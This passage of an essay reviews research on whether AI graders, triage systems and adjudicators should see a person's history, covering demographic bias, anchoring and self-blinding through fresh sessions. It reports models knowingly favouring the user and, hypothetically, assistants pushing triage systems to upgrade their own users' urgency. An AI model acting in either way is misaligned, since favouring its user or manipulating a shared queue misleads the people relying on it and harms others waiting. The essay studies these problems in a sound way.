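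Essays are harder to grade. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports research in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than people and did not reliably reproduce human judgement. Giving the grader a student's history wouldn't obviously help, because a grader that is too generous to everyone has the wrong standard.

### What the work gives away

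Information about a student's background can change the mark a model gives, even when the model has no record of the student's earlier work. In *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored writing by 652 adolescents. Adding demographic details raised scores by about 2.2 points out of 100 on average. The increase was significant for White, Hispanic and mixed-race students but not for Black or Asian ones. The researchers had to invent some of the details, such as religion and family income.

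Adding a rubric instead lowered scores by about three points, and with both additions the average returned to roughly where it had started. However, the two models then agreed much less about individual students, which a school that checked only the average would have missed. The correlation between their scores was 0.38, compared with 0.76 when they had the rubric alone. *Beyond the Score* examined the models' reasons for their scores on the same texts and found that demographic details also changed the criteria they applied. The models often gave more weight to formal structure and less to emotional depth or cultural expression. A student who appealed might therefore read a sensible explanation without realising that the model would have explained the same essay differently for someone else.

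The size of such effects may depend on how information about the student reaches the model. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six ways of conveying a person's background to a model and found that the choice can change the conclusions about bias. A grader that gives the same marks when only the student's name changes may still mark differently because of a sentence in the student's profile.

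Blinding also can't remove clues in the work itself. In *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, eight models each marked two pages of mathematics 30 times. The pages had the same right and wrong answers and both deserved 67%, but one mentioned Whole Foods, a Tesla and violin recitals, while the other mentioned Dollar General, a pickup truck and quinceañeras. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the wealthier-sounding page about ten points more, and GPT-4 Turbo gave it two points more. Five models showed no difference, but several of those gave both pages full marks despite the mistakes. The study used only one pair of pages, and the models it tested are now old.

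Writing style is even harder to hide. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could infer students' backgrounds from their essays. When it gave a guess, it was right about gender 86% to 96% of the time and about first-language background 75% to 87% of the time. On some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. Identifying them might have changed how it marked them, but the most recognisable essays may also have contained the most unusual English, which could have affected the score directly.

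In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested whether writing style alone affects the marks an AI grader gives. They wrote correct answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways, with grammar mistakes, in casual language and in non-native phrasing, trying to keep the content the same. Two models marked all the versions out of 10, with explicit instructions not to penalise style. The table shows how many points the rewritten essays lost on average.

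| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Casual language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Marks for mathematics and programming barely changed, though the models gave nearly all the mathematics work close to full marks, which left little room for a penalty. The essay results are more worrying, but wording is part of an argument, and a casual rewrite can make it less precise. The researchers also wrote both versions themselves, and the models' marks agreed only weakly with human scores. Still, almost two points is a large loss when the models were told to ignore style.

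Whether this is a fault depends on the exam. Grammar is part of what a language exam assesses, but it should hardly matter in a history exam if the school has promised to mark only knowledge. The school could try hiding students' writing style from the grader by having a separate model rewrite every answer in plain English first. It would have to check the rewritten answers carefully, because the model may also repair weak arguments.

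### Two essays that both score 70

Suppose two students hand in essays that both score 70. One student has averaged 80 until now, and the other has averaged 50. Kelley's equation, which the American psychologist Truman Kelley developed in the 1920s, estimates each student's ability:

estimated ability = r × observed score + (1 − r) × prior mean.

Here r is the *reliability* of the score, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability rather than luck or inconsistent marking. The prior mean is the score one would expect before reading the essay. Kelley used the average of the student's group, but the student's own earlier average can play the same role. With a reliability of 0.8, the estimates are

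- earlier average of 80: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 80 = 72
- earlier average of 50: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66

A student who usually gets 80 probably had a bad day, and one who usually gets 50 probably had a good one. If the reliability figure is correct and the earlier averages are a fair guide, these estimates of ability will be more accurate on average than the raw scores.

But they will not be much closer. Suppose students' true ability differs from their earlier average with a standard deviation of 8 points, and luck and marking errors add a standard deviation of 4. The reliability is then 8²/(8² + 4²) = 0.8. The typical error of the raw score is 4 points, and that of Kelley's estimate is 4 × √0.8, or about 3.6. To reduce the typical error by 0.4 points, the grader has to score two essays of equal quality six points apart.

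The less reliable the marking, the more weight the equation gives to the past. With a reliability of 0.5, the same essays would receive 75 and 60. An inconsistent marker therefore has the most to gain from knowing who wrote an essay, but making the marking more consistent would be better. If all the error came from marking, averaging two independent marks would reduce the typical error from 4 points to about 2.8. That is a bigger improvement than history offers, and it treats equal essays equally. However, the second marker has to make different mistakes from the first. Averaging three runs of the same model did not consistently help Zhou and colleagues identify weak reports.

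Students in England protested in 2020 when expectations affected their grades. The pandemic had cancelled the A-level exams that decide university places, so the regulator, Ofqual, adjusted teachers' assessments using a statistical model that relied heavily on each school's past results. Nearly 40% of grades came out lower than the teachers had proposed. Students objected that the results of earlier pupils had determined their own, and the government abandoned the adjusted grades within days. This case is more extreme than Kelley's because there were no exam scripts, but students would have had a milder form of the same complaint if the adjustment had been based on their own past marks.

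When a mark certifies a piece of work, both students should get 70. A university that wants to estimate their ability can read their transcripts and weight the earlier marks as it likes. If each mark already includes an adjustment for earlier ones, the university will unknowingly count them twice. A tutoring program choosing the next exercise should instead use 72 and 66, because nobody loses a place or a prize if one student starts on a slightly easier problem.

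A school may also decide to reward improvement, which makes a student's earlier marks relevant. It could give a separate mark for progress, so that readers can tell it apart from the mark for the essay itself. A student's earlier work also matters when a new essay is so much better that somebody else may have written it. The school can investigate who wrote the essay after marking it, and give the student a chance to explain.

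### What feedback gains from a student's history

A teacher who has read a student's last three essays can point out that all of them ignored the opposing side, but a grader that sees only the fourth essay can't. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that students prefer comments that show knowledge of their work. But the paper's own experiment shows what can happen when a model receives a label instead of that knowledge.

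Researchers had four models comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders, changing only one sentence about the student in the prompt. When the sentence said the student did not meet academic standards, the comments focused on spelling and grammar and used words such as "should" and "avoid". When it said the student exceeded standards, comments on the same essays more often suggested developing an idea or answering a counterargument. Students labeled as English learners received more corrections of their English and less advice about evidence. Students described as Black received more praise and less criticism, which may feel kinder but gives them less guidance on how to improve.

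Tan and colleagues also counted how often the comments used the 20 words most typical of each label. Labelling a student an English learner raised the share of that label's words from 4.9% to about 8.7%. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen words that were more common in those comments. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than labels. The models were mostly old by the time the study appeared, and the researchers didn't measure whether students learned less from the altered comments.

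Some of these changes might help. A student with a learning disability may find shorter sentences easier to follow, and Tan and colleagues say that adapting to students may be better than treating them all alike, provided that the approach is explicit and accountable. But the label is a poor basis for adapting, because it leaves the model to assume what such students usually need. Earlier essays and the teacher's comments on them would show what this student needs. That history might introduce its own biases, since a student who once struggled with spelling could keep receiving spelling corrections long after improving. A feedback system should therefore give recent work more weight and let students correct their profiles.

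A school can give impartial marks and personal feedback by separating the two tasks. One model marks the essay without seeing the student's name or history, and the school records the mark. A second model then reads the essay, the mark and the student's earlier work, and writes the comments. It should not be able to change the mark, since reading about a student's hard year might lead it to add a few points.

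Hiding students' names from an AI grader achieves little if the teacher can see them while revising its marks. A registered experiment, *Teacher Biases and AI*, is designed to study how teachers and AI mark together by having teachers mark the same script under different student names, with or without help from AI. Schools that use AI to suggest marks could keep the names hidden until the teacher has approved them.

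## How much of a patient's history should AI triage see?

A patient's earlier illnesses can affect how soon they need a doctor, so triage differs from essay grading, where a student's earlier marks shouldn't count. Emergency departments triage patients because they have too few staff and beds to treat everyone at once. A nurse talks to each new arrival for a few minutes, usually before a diagnosis, and decides who can safely wait.

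Zhang (2026) reports in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* that about 80% to 94% of American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels:

- Level 1: the patient needs immediate treatment to stay alive.
- Level 2: the patient is at high risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress.
- Level 3: the patient is stable but will probably need at least two resources, such as blood tests and a scan.
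- Level 4: the patient will probably need one resource.
- Level 5: the patient will probably need none.

*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits that found errors in 32.2% of ESI ratings, including 3.3% that gave the patient too low a priority (*under-triage*). Most errors therefore gave the patient too high a priority (*over-triage*), which takes staff and beds away from other patients. The under-triage rate is low partly because few patients are gravely ill. Zhang, apparently describing the same research, puts the error rate among high-urgency cases at about a third.

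### When the past is part of the case

Suppose two people arrive with chest pain and a pulse of 110. One has always been healthy, while the other had a hip operation three weeks ago and once had a blood clot in a leg. Either could have a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks blood flow in the lungs and can kill. Doctors often estimate its likelihood with the Wells score, which gives 1.5 points each for a pulse above 100, surgery in the past four weeks and an earlier clot. If no other item applies, the first patient scores 1.5 and the second 4.5, where anything above 4 counts as likely. The difference comes entirely from their histories.

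Ranking the second patient higher is impartial, because the rule is to treat the greatest need first and the operation is evidence of need. But the system may not need to look the operation up, since most patients can mention it themselves. In Zhu and colleagues' test of AI triage interviews, the model playing the clinician starts with the initial measurements and some earlier records. The model playing the patient is given the symptoms, medicines and medical history, which the clinician model has to ask about. Some facts are given to both. A stored record helps most when the patient is confused, or doesn't realise that a daily tablet matters.

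### What the record adds to accuracy

Researchers could test whether past records improve AI triage by having one model rank the same patients with and without them, then counting the emergencies it missed each time. The closest comparisons so far differ in other ways too. The systematic review *From Conventional to Intelligent Triage* describes a model with an AUC of up to 0.93, compared with 0.85 for variables related to the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who didn't. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* also cites models that used health records and identified more high-risk patients than the ESI did. But better software might have beaten the ESI even without the records, so we can't credit the whole gain to patients' histories.

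Language models may also use histories badly. Chen, Luo and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Emergency Department Revisit Predictors*, gave several models full records from Stanford's emergency department and asked which patients would return within 30 days. The models scored between 0.30 and 0.42 on F1, which combines the share of actual returns a model predicts with the share of its predicted returns that are correct. A conventional statistical model using only the structured data scored 0.46. The language models' explanations suggested that they gave too much weight to medical history, though the prompt included an instruction to "pay special attention to patterns in previous visits", which may have contributed. The language models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are also old, and predicting a return visit is a different task from triage.

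A hospital can improve a model's triage without using the patient's history. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, gave a model a triage guideline and similar cases. Over-triage fell from 28.8% to 12.7%, and under-triage fell from 1.7% to 1.3%.

### Whether the model uses what it reads

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested whether models revise their triage ratings as an interview proceeds. They used 425 simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient, based on hospital records. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, assigned an ESI level after the first four turns, which contained the main complaint, and again at four later points as the nurse asked about medical history and took vital signs.

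The models scored 0.59 to 0.70 when they read the finished record, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct level and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They all did worse with the conversations, and the later turns barely helped. Deleting parts of the later conversation made almost no difference, but deleting the complaint usually lowered the score. When the researchers moved the complaint to the end, the final score returned to normal. The models were therefore relying on the complaint, wherever it appeared.

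The models could still find warning signs in the later turns when asked to look for them. But as the evidence accumulated, the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the correct triage level a lower probability. In another test, which used 50 of the conversations, models and clinicians could wait for more information before deciding. Three clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, and the best model scored 0.295. The clinicians' scores are surprisingly high, since nurses err about a third of the time on this scale. The simulated cases may therefore have been unusually clear, which would make the models' failure look worse.

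These results suggest that a patient may gain nothing by telling an AI triage nurse about the hip operation. The hospital might do better by having the system turn the interview into a structured record before scoring it. A second model would be a poor safeguard, because the six models agreed with one another more than with the correct answers.

### When a true diagnosis misleads

Doctors can also fix on the first thing they read. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 emergency visits by American veterans who had heart failure in their records and arrived short of breath. Both heart failure and pulmonary embolism can cause breathlessness. The triage note giving the reason for the visit mentioned heart failure in only 4.1% of cases.

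| | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to test, if tested | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Embolism diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

These figures adjust for other differences between the patients. The last row includes embolisms that doctors found during the visit. So doctors caught roughly one in 15 embolisms during the visit when the note mentioned heart failure, and one in five when it didn't. Both groups of patients seem to have been equally likely to have an embolism, but the mention of heart failure may have led doctors to look for one less often.

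This wasn't an experiment, so other explanations are possible. Patients may have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart failure was acting up again, in which case the note only recorded what the doctor also heard. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, a reply to critics, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that controlled experiments would be useful.

Ly and colleagues suggest presenting doctors with symptoms rather than specific diagnoses. An AI system could do this by putting "short of breath" in the complaint and listing heart failure with the rest of the history further down. This placement may matter even more for language models, because Srirag and colleagues' models relied heavily on the complaint. The system could also state how common each possible cause is, since *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* notes that explicit base rates can usefully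 guide clinicians.

### When the record contains opinions

Some entries in a medical record give an earlier clinician's opinion of the patient. In a randomised experiment at an American medical centre, 413 medical students and junior doctors read one of two notes about a fictional man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. Both notes gave the same medical facts, but one called the man "narcotic dependent" and cast doubt on his pain, while the other used neutral language.

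Readers of the hostile note had a lower opinion of the patient than readers of the neutral note, averaging 20.3 compared with 25.1 on a scale from 7 to 35. The junior doctors who read it also chose weaker pain treatment, at 4.7 compared with 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7. Only 45% of the hostile note's readers thought its author had a neutral or positive attitude to the patient, so many noticed the tone, but it still influenced them as a group. The experiment used a note with many hostile phrases, so a typical note probably has a weaker effect.

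Estimates of how often stigmatizing language appears in patient records depend on how broadly it is defined. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found it in 42.8% to 59.1% of several kinds of notes. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* used a much narrower word list and found it in one of every 40 hospital admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients than in those about White patients.

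Researchers could easily repeat the sickle cell experiment with a language model. For now, the closest evidence is Zhang's test of GPT-4o-mini on 220 emergency visits. Zhang added a favourable or unfavourable version of 32 details, such as whether the patient kept appointments or had private insurance. For three-quarters of these details, the two versions produced significantly different ESI scores. Some details moved the score in the same direction whichever version Zhang added.

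This is weak evidence, because the model is small and old, and some of the details may be relevant. A patient who left hospital last week, for example, may well be in more danger. But Zhang also shows how a seemingly neutral detail can introduce bias. At the same level of urgency, White patients were more likely than Black patients to arrive by ambulance, so a model that treats arrival by ambulance as a sign of severe illness will tend to favour White patients.

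### Changing only the patient's background

Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran a far larger test, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that AI models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Bias in triage can therefore mean over-triage or unnecessary procedures as well as neglect.

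AI triage needs some personal details, since age and sex affect the risk of many illnesses. Income is much easier to leave out, because it doesn't help a nurse judge how dangerous today's symptoms are.

### What a friend's opinion did to ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users in the United States connect their medical records, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included misleading reassurance, such as a friend saying that it was nothing serious, or misleading alarm.

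These comments mattered mainly in borderline cases, where doctors considered two neighbouring levels of urgency reasonable. They increased the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 40 changes in the test, with or without a comment, 21 were towards less urgent care, which is the more dangerous direction. Of the 32 changes that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable. The comments had no significant effect in clear cases. Race, sex and obstacles to care also had no significant effect, though the test was too small to rule out important differences between groups.

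ChatGPT Health made headlines for under-triaging 52% of emergencies, telling patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But the emergencies in the main test covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, it missed none.

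In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, adding laboratory results, vital signs and examination findings raised the system's overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. But the system under-triaged 56.2% of emergencies with these findings and 46.9% without them. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the extra information clearly didn't solve under-triage of emergencies, the most dangerous problem. An institution that adds medical records to its triage system should therefore measure missed emergencies separately from average accuracy. The researchers used a new conversation for every message, so they didn't test how connected records or memories of earlier chats would affect triage.

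The failure rate also depends on how the model has to answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six other models the same four emergency cases. With the original wording, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's voice, the rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter.

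In many of the free answers that counted as failures, the advice was to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. In those cases the models needed more information about the patient's present condition, which memory of earlier conversations could not supply.

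### What belongs in an urgency score

A triage score should include a clinical fact when it changes the estimate of how much danger the patient is in now. A recent operation matters for someone with chest pain but usually not for someone with a cut finger. The system should receive each fact with its date and source, so that a nurse can check a doubtful entry.

Earlier clinicians' opinions are harder to classify. A cardiologist's view that last month's chest pain came from the heart is expert evidence, but a remark that the patient exaggerates is mostly a judgment of character. The triage system should instead be given the events behind that remark, such as which drugs the patient took and when. Drug use can be an emergency, so deleting every mention of it would be dangerous. Language models can help detect judgmental wording, but a clinician should check that the edited record has kept the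 medical facts.

The wording used to describe earlier visits matters. Three visits for the same headache may mean that doctors have missed something serious, and a list of dates and complaints lets the system detect this pattern. A label such as "frequent visitor" could instead lead it to give the complaint less weight. Readers of the hostile sickle cell note often picked out a similar phrase, "in our ED frequently", as a sign of the author's attitude.

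AI triage generally shouldn't consider a patient's preferences or their rapport with an assistant when rating urgency. The staff treating a patient should know if they want a female doctor or dislike a particular drug, but neither makes the illness more dangerous.

The hardest case is a patient who never complains. A year of their conversations with an AI assistant may indicate that when they rate their pain 8 out of 10, something is badly wrong. This history is useful, but it would help only patients who have such an assistant, and stored profiles can also make models agree with users too readily. A nurse can learn much the same thing by asking every patient whether the pain stops them from walking or sleeping.

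### One patient and the queue

A personal assistant advises one person on whether to go to hospital. If missing an emergency is 99 times as bad for that person as an unnecessary trip, the assistant should advise going whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1%. A hospital's triage system has to compare patients. Someone with a 2% chance of an emergency was right to come in, but shouldn't go ahead of someone with a 20% chance.

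The two roles conflict when assistants argue for their own users to get priority. Suppose one doctor spends 15 minutes on each patient, and ten people are waiting, two of them truly at level 2 and eight at the less urgent level 3. The doctor sees the two urgent patients first. Now suppose assistants persuade the triage system to move four of the others up to level 2, and the doctor sees all six level 2 patients in random order. The urgent patients' average place in the queue falls from 1.5 to 3.5, so they wait half an hour longer on average. If all ten reach level 2, the scale no longer separates urgent patients from the rest. The urgent patients' average place then falls to 5.5, and they wait an hour longer than they would have with accurate levels.

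The hospital can avoid this by accepting facts from an assistant but not its urgency rating. The assistant could help a patient remember when an operation took place, list their medicines and describe what has changed since this morning. The hospital's own system would then ask every patient the same basic questions and assign the urgency level. If one company supplies both products, the triage system shouldn't see the assistant's memory of its user. Patients also need a way to report getting worse while they wait, and new symptoms should change their place in the queue even if repeated pleading doesn't.

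Differences in how complete patients' records are can also make triage unfair. A patient who has always used the same hospital may have every risk factor on file, while a visitor from another city has a blank record. If 10% of patients with chest pain have had recent surgery, the system should start by assuming a 10% chance that a visitor with chest pain has too. Assuming that the visitor has no risk factors would lower their priority just because their records are elsewhere. It would be better still for the system to ask the visitor about recent operations.

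A hospital can test its triage system for fairness by having it compare patients directly. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) has models rank emergency patients in pairs, using current medicines as a stand-in for medical history. In a swap test, the hospital would keep each patient's clinical facts fixed and swap everything else between them, such as insurance, the tone of old notes and how well they express themselves. Zhu and colleagues' simulated patients would suit this test because they can vary in how much they talk and how confidently they remember while their medical facts stay the same. If the system ranks the more articulate version of the same patient first, it is ranking people partly by how well they talk.

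## Can a system use relevant history and ignore the rest?

A patient's record may include both last month's operation, which a triage system needs, and a remark that the patient exaggerates pain. The hospital can delete the remark before the model reads the record, or leave it in and tell the model to disregard it. Courts often use the second method. When a judge sits without a jury, the same judge who rules evidence inadmissible must then disregard it when deciding the case.

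### What judges did with evidence they had to ignore

In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) tested 265 American judges at five training conferences. The judges read short invented cases and decided each one. For every case, one group read a version without the inadmissible information, and another read the same version with it added. In five of the seven cases, the second group also had to rule on whether they could use the information, and for those cases the table counts only those in the second group who ruled that they could not.

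| Information the judges had to ignore | Decision | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's damaging admission to a lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Alleged rape victim's sexual history | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
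| Injured plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What the police found in a search | Found the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession taken after the suspect asked for a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

In the settlement case, a teacher had lost his right arm in a truck accident. The judges read a reminder that they could not use anything from the settlement talks, but those who had heard the demand for $10 million awarded nearly three times as much as those who had heard no figure. Excluding evidence also seemed to do little to reduce its effect. Of the judges who excluded the plaintiff's admission to his lawyer, 29.2% found for him, compared with 25% of the few who allowed it as evidence.

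The old fraud convictions are the closest of these to a conduct record. They had nothing to do with how much pain the plaintiff was in, although they might have made him a less believable witness. They lowered the average award by 12%, but the difference was only marginally significant.

The judges did better in the search and confession cases. The study was large enough to detect a big effect in those two cases but could easily have missed a small one. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may be more careful when a higher court is likely to review the decision. They also consider whether judges used the forbidden evidence on purpose to reach a just result. The settlement case counts against this, because it is hard to see why justice would require a smaller award for a man whose lawyer had asked for little.

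Jurors have similar trouble. *Brain Lessons* quotes a meta-analysis which found that inadmissible evidence still had a small but robust effect on verdicts after the judge told jurors to ignore it. Evidence favouring the prosecution had a stronger effect when the judge gave no reason for excluding it, or said only that it was obtained illegally.

A record can change what people think they see. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared an unknown offender's face with three possible matches. They thought the person said to have committed similar crimes looked more like the offender, although the researchers had assigned those histories at random. Someone whose perception has changed this way can't correct for it just by giving the record less weight at the end.

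Wistrich and colleagues therefore recommend that one judge run the settlement talks and rule on disputed evidence, and that another decide the case. This makes extra work for courts because the second judge has to learn the case from the beginning. An AI system can divide the work much more easily by starting a fresh session.

### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

Christian and Mazor asked whether language models could do any better than people. They ran their 60 disputes with each party in turn as the user and measured a model's preference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing party A. Making A the user raised GPT-4.1's log-odds of choosing A by an average of 9.34, about the distance from a 1% chance to a 99% chance. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the shift was 16.10 and favoured the user in every dispute.

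They then added one of three instructions. The first told the model not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, the second told it to ignore the fact that one party was the user, and the third told it to answer as if it didn't know which party that was. Qwen still strongly favoured the user under all three. GPT-4.1's preference shrank under the second and third but remained significant. The first turned GPT-4.1 against the user, with an average shift of 5.94 in the other direction, about the distance from 95% to 5%. A mediation service that added such a line to its prompt could penalise whichever party was the user.

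A second experiment used 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. The models answered each one with every combination of two genders and four racial groups, and once with the pronoun "they" and no gender or race given. This last answer served as the blind answer. The table shows how far the other answers were from it on average, in log-odds.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
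|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, but the differences between groups mostly shrank, and with the redacted version they were no longer significant. Both can happen because an instruction can change a model's answers about everyone. For example, both models became more likely to answer yes when told to ignore race and gender. A bank that compared only approval rates by group might conclude that the instruction was working and not notice that it had also loosened the bank's lending standard.

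In some cases the bias also reversed, which the averages don't show. GPT-4.1 originally favoured male applicants for a scholarship, but when Christian and Mazor asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, it favoured female applicants by a wider margin.

The answer a system gives without seeing race or gender is a good baseline for measuring their influence, but it isn't necessarily right. A model can reject a good loan application without knowing the applicant's race, so an institution still has to check blind decisions against the rule it is applying.

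### Asking a copy that never knew

Unlike people, a model can find out what it would have decided without a piece of information by using a fresh copy of itself. Christian and Mazor call this *self-blinding*. They gave each model a tool that sent a prompt of the model's choosing to a new session and returned the answer, so the model could remove the biasing details from a case and get its copy's decision on the rest.

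The models were not very good at doing this unprompted. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. They almost never used it when told not to discriminate. The prompts GPT-4.1 wrote after being told to ignore race and gender never stated the person's race or gender, but a third of them contained gendered pronouns, as did 78% of Qwen's. Sometimes a model left out the question, as though its copy could see the conversation.

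The researchers therefore wrote correct redactions themselves and showed each model the answer a copy of it had given to the redacted version. In the loan and scholarship cases, both models mostly accepted that answer. Their decisions were closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, and significant differences between groups disappeared.

In the disputes, the copy read about "Person D" and "Person Q" instead of "me" and "them". Qwen followed its copy 94% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 89% when it didn't, compared with 83% and 76% for GPT-4.1. So some favouritism remained, though much less than with the instructions alone. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. That may be too strong, because a model that still has the labels "my side" and "their side" in its prompt could lean towards the user as it did before, without separately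 deciding to overrule its copy.

An adjudicating system doesn't need this last step. Its builder usually knows in advance which details could bias a decision, so the builder's software can redact the case, send it to a fresh session and adopt that session's verdict. The model with access to the parties' identities then can't overrule it. Self-blinding seems more useful for a general assistant, whose builder can't predict what users will ask it to judge.

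GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are old, and newer models may follow such instructions better. Christian and Mazor have published their test cases, so an institution can repeat the experiment on the model it intends to use.

### Warning a model about a bad record

Sometimes a model should use a record without trusting it completely. A list of strikes may still include one that the platform has overturned, and a medical record may leave out an operation at another hospital. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested how four models handled a record with gaps.

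Each model in this test checked claims about documents rather than people. Engineers publish the internet's technical standards as numbered documents, and a new one often replaces an old one. The model checked an answer that cited one of these documents as current. It could read the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents, but the researchers had removed any sentence announcing the replacement. In some conditions, the prompt also included a line from an official-looking record. The researchers had deleted the replacements of 24 documents from that record, so it wrongly listed those documents as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 errors each model caught.

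| Model | Texts alone | With the faulty record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Gemini detected almost every error when it had only the texts, but almost none when it also had a record that contradicted them. The wording of the record made little difference. Even with the accurate note "no replacement recorded", the models missed far more errors than they did without a record. Similarly, the words "no earlier violations" on a banned user's new account could mislead a moderation system.

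With the warning, three of the four models performed about as well as they had with the texts alone, but their earlier mistakes also returned. The test included 48 documents that engineers had updated but not replaced, and the record correctly listed them all as in force. GPT-5.5 wrongly called eight of them replaced when it had only the texts, none when it had the record, and eight again when it had both the record and the warning. The figures for Gemini were six, none and six. So the warned models seem to have ignored the record rather than weighing it against the texts. An institution that wants its system to give a doubtful record some weight can't assume a warning will achieve this.

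The warning still worked much better than the instruction that failed to stop GPT-4.1 from anchoring on an earlier score. The tasks were very different, but one explanation is that the warning gave the models a reason to doubt the information. Wistrich and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier research on people, who are most likely to succeed in ignoring information when its credibility has been questioned. Even so, correcting the record is better than warning about it. With an accurate record, the models caught 47 or 48 of the 48 replaced documents.

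### Deciding in stages

Forensic scientists have developed a procedure for using information without letting it influence the whole analysis. A fingerprint examiner who compares a smudged print from a crime scene with a suspect's clear print may find details in the smudge because the clear print has them. Background facts can also influence the comparison. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) reports that over 40% of formal requests for fingerprint examinations mention the suspect's criminal history, and that expert examiners have reached conflicting conclusions about the same prints when the background story changed. It adds that willpower doesn't remove such biases and that trying hard to suppress them can make them worse.

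Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed linear sequential unmasking. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the examiner first analyses the crime-scene print alone and writes down its distinctive features, and only then looks at the suspect's print. The examiner may make only limited changes afterwards and must note each one. A later version also covers other relevant information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* says examiners should receive this information in an order that favours the most objective, most relevant and least biasing items.

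An adjudicating system could follow a similar procedure:

1. A fresh session decides on the case file alone, and the institution logs the verdict, the reasons and the estimated probability.
2. The software adds only the kinds of history that a published list allows for this decision.
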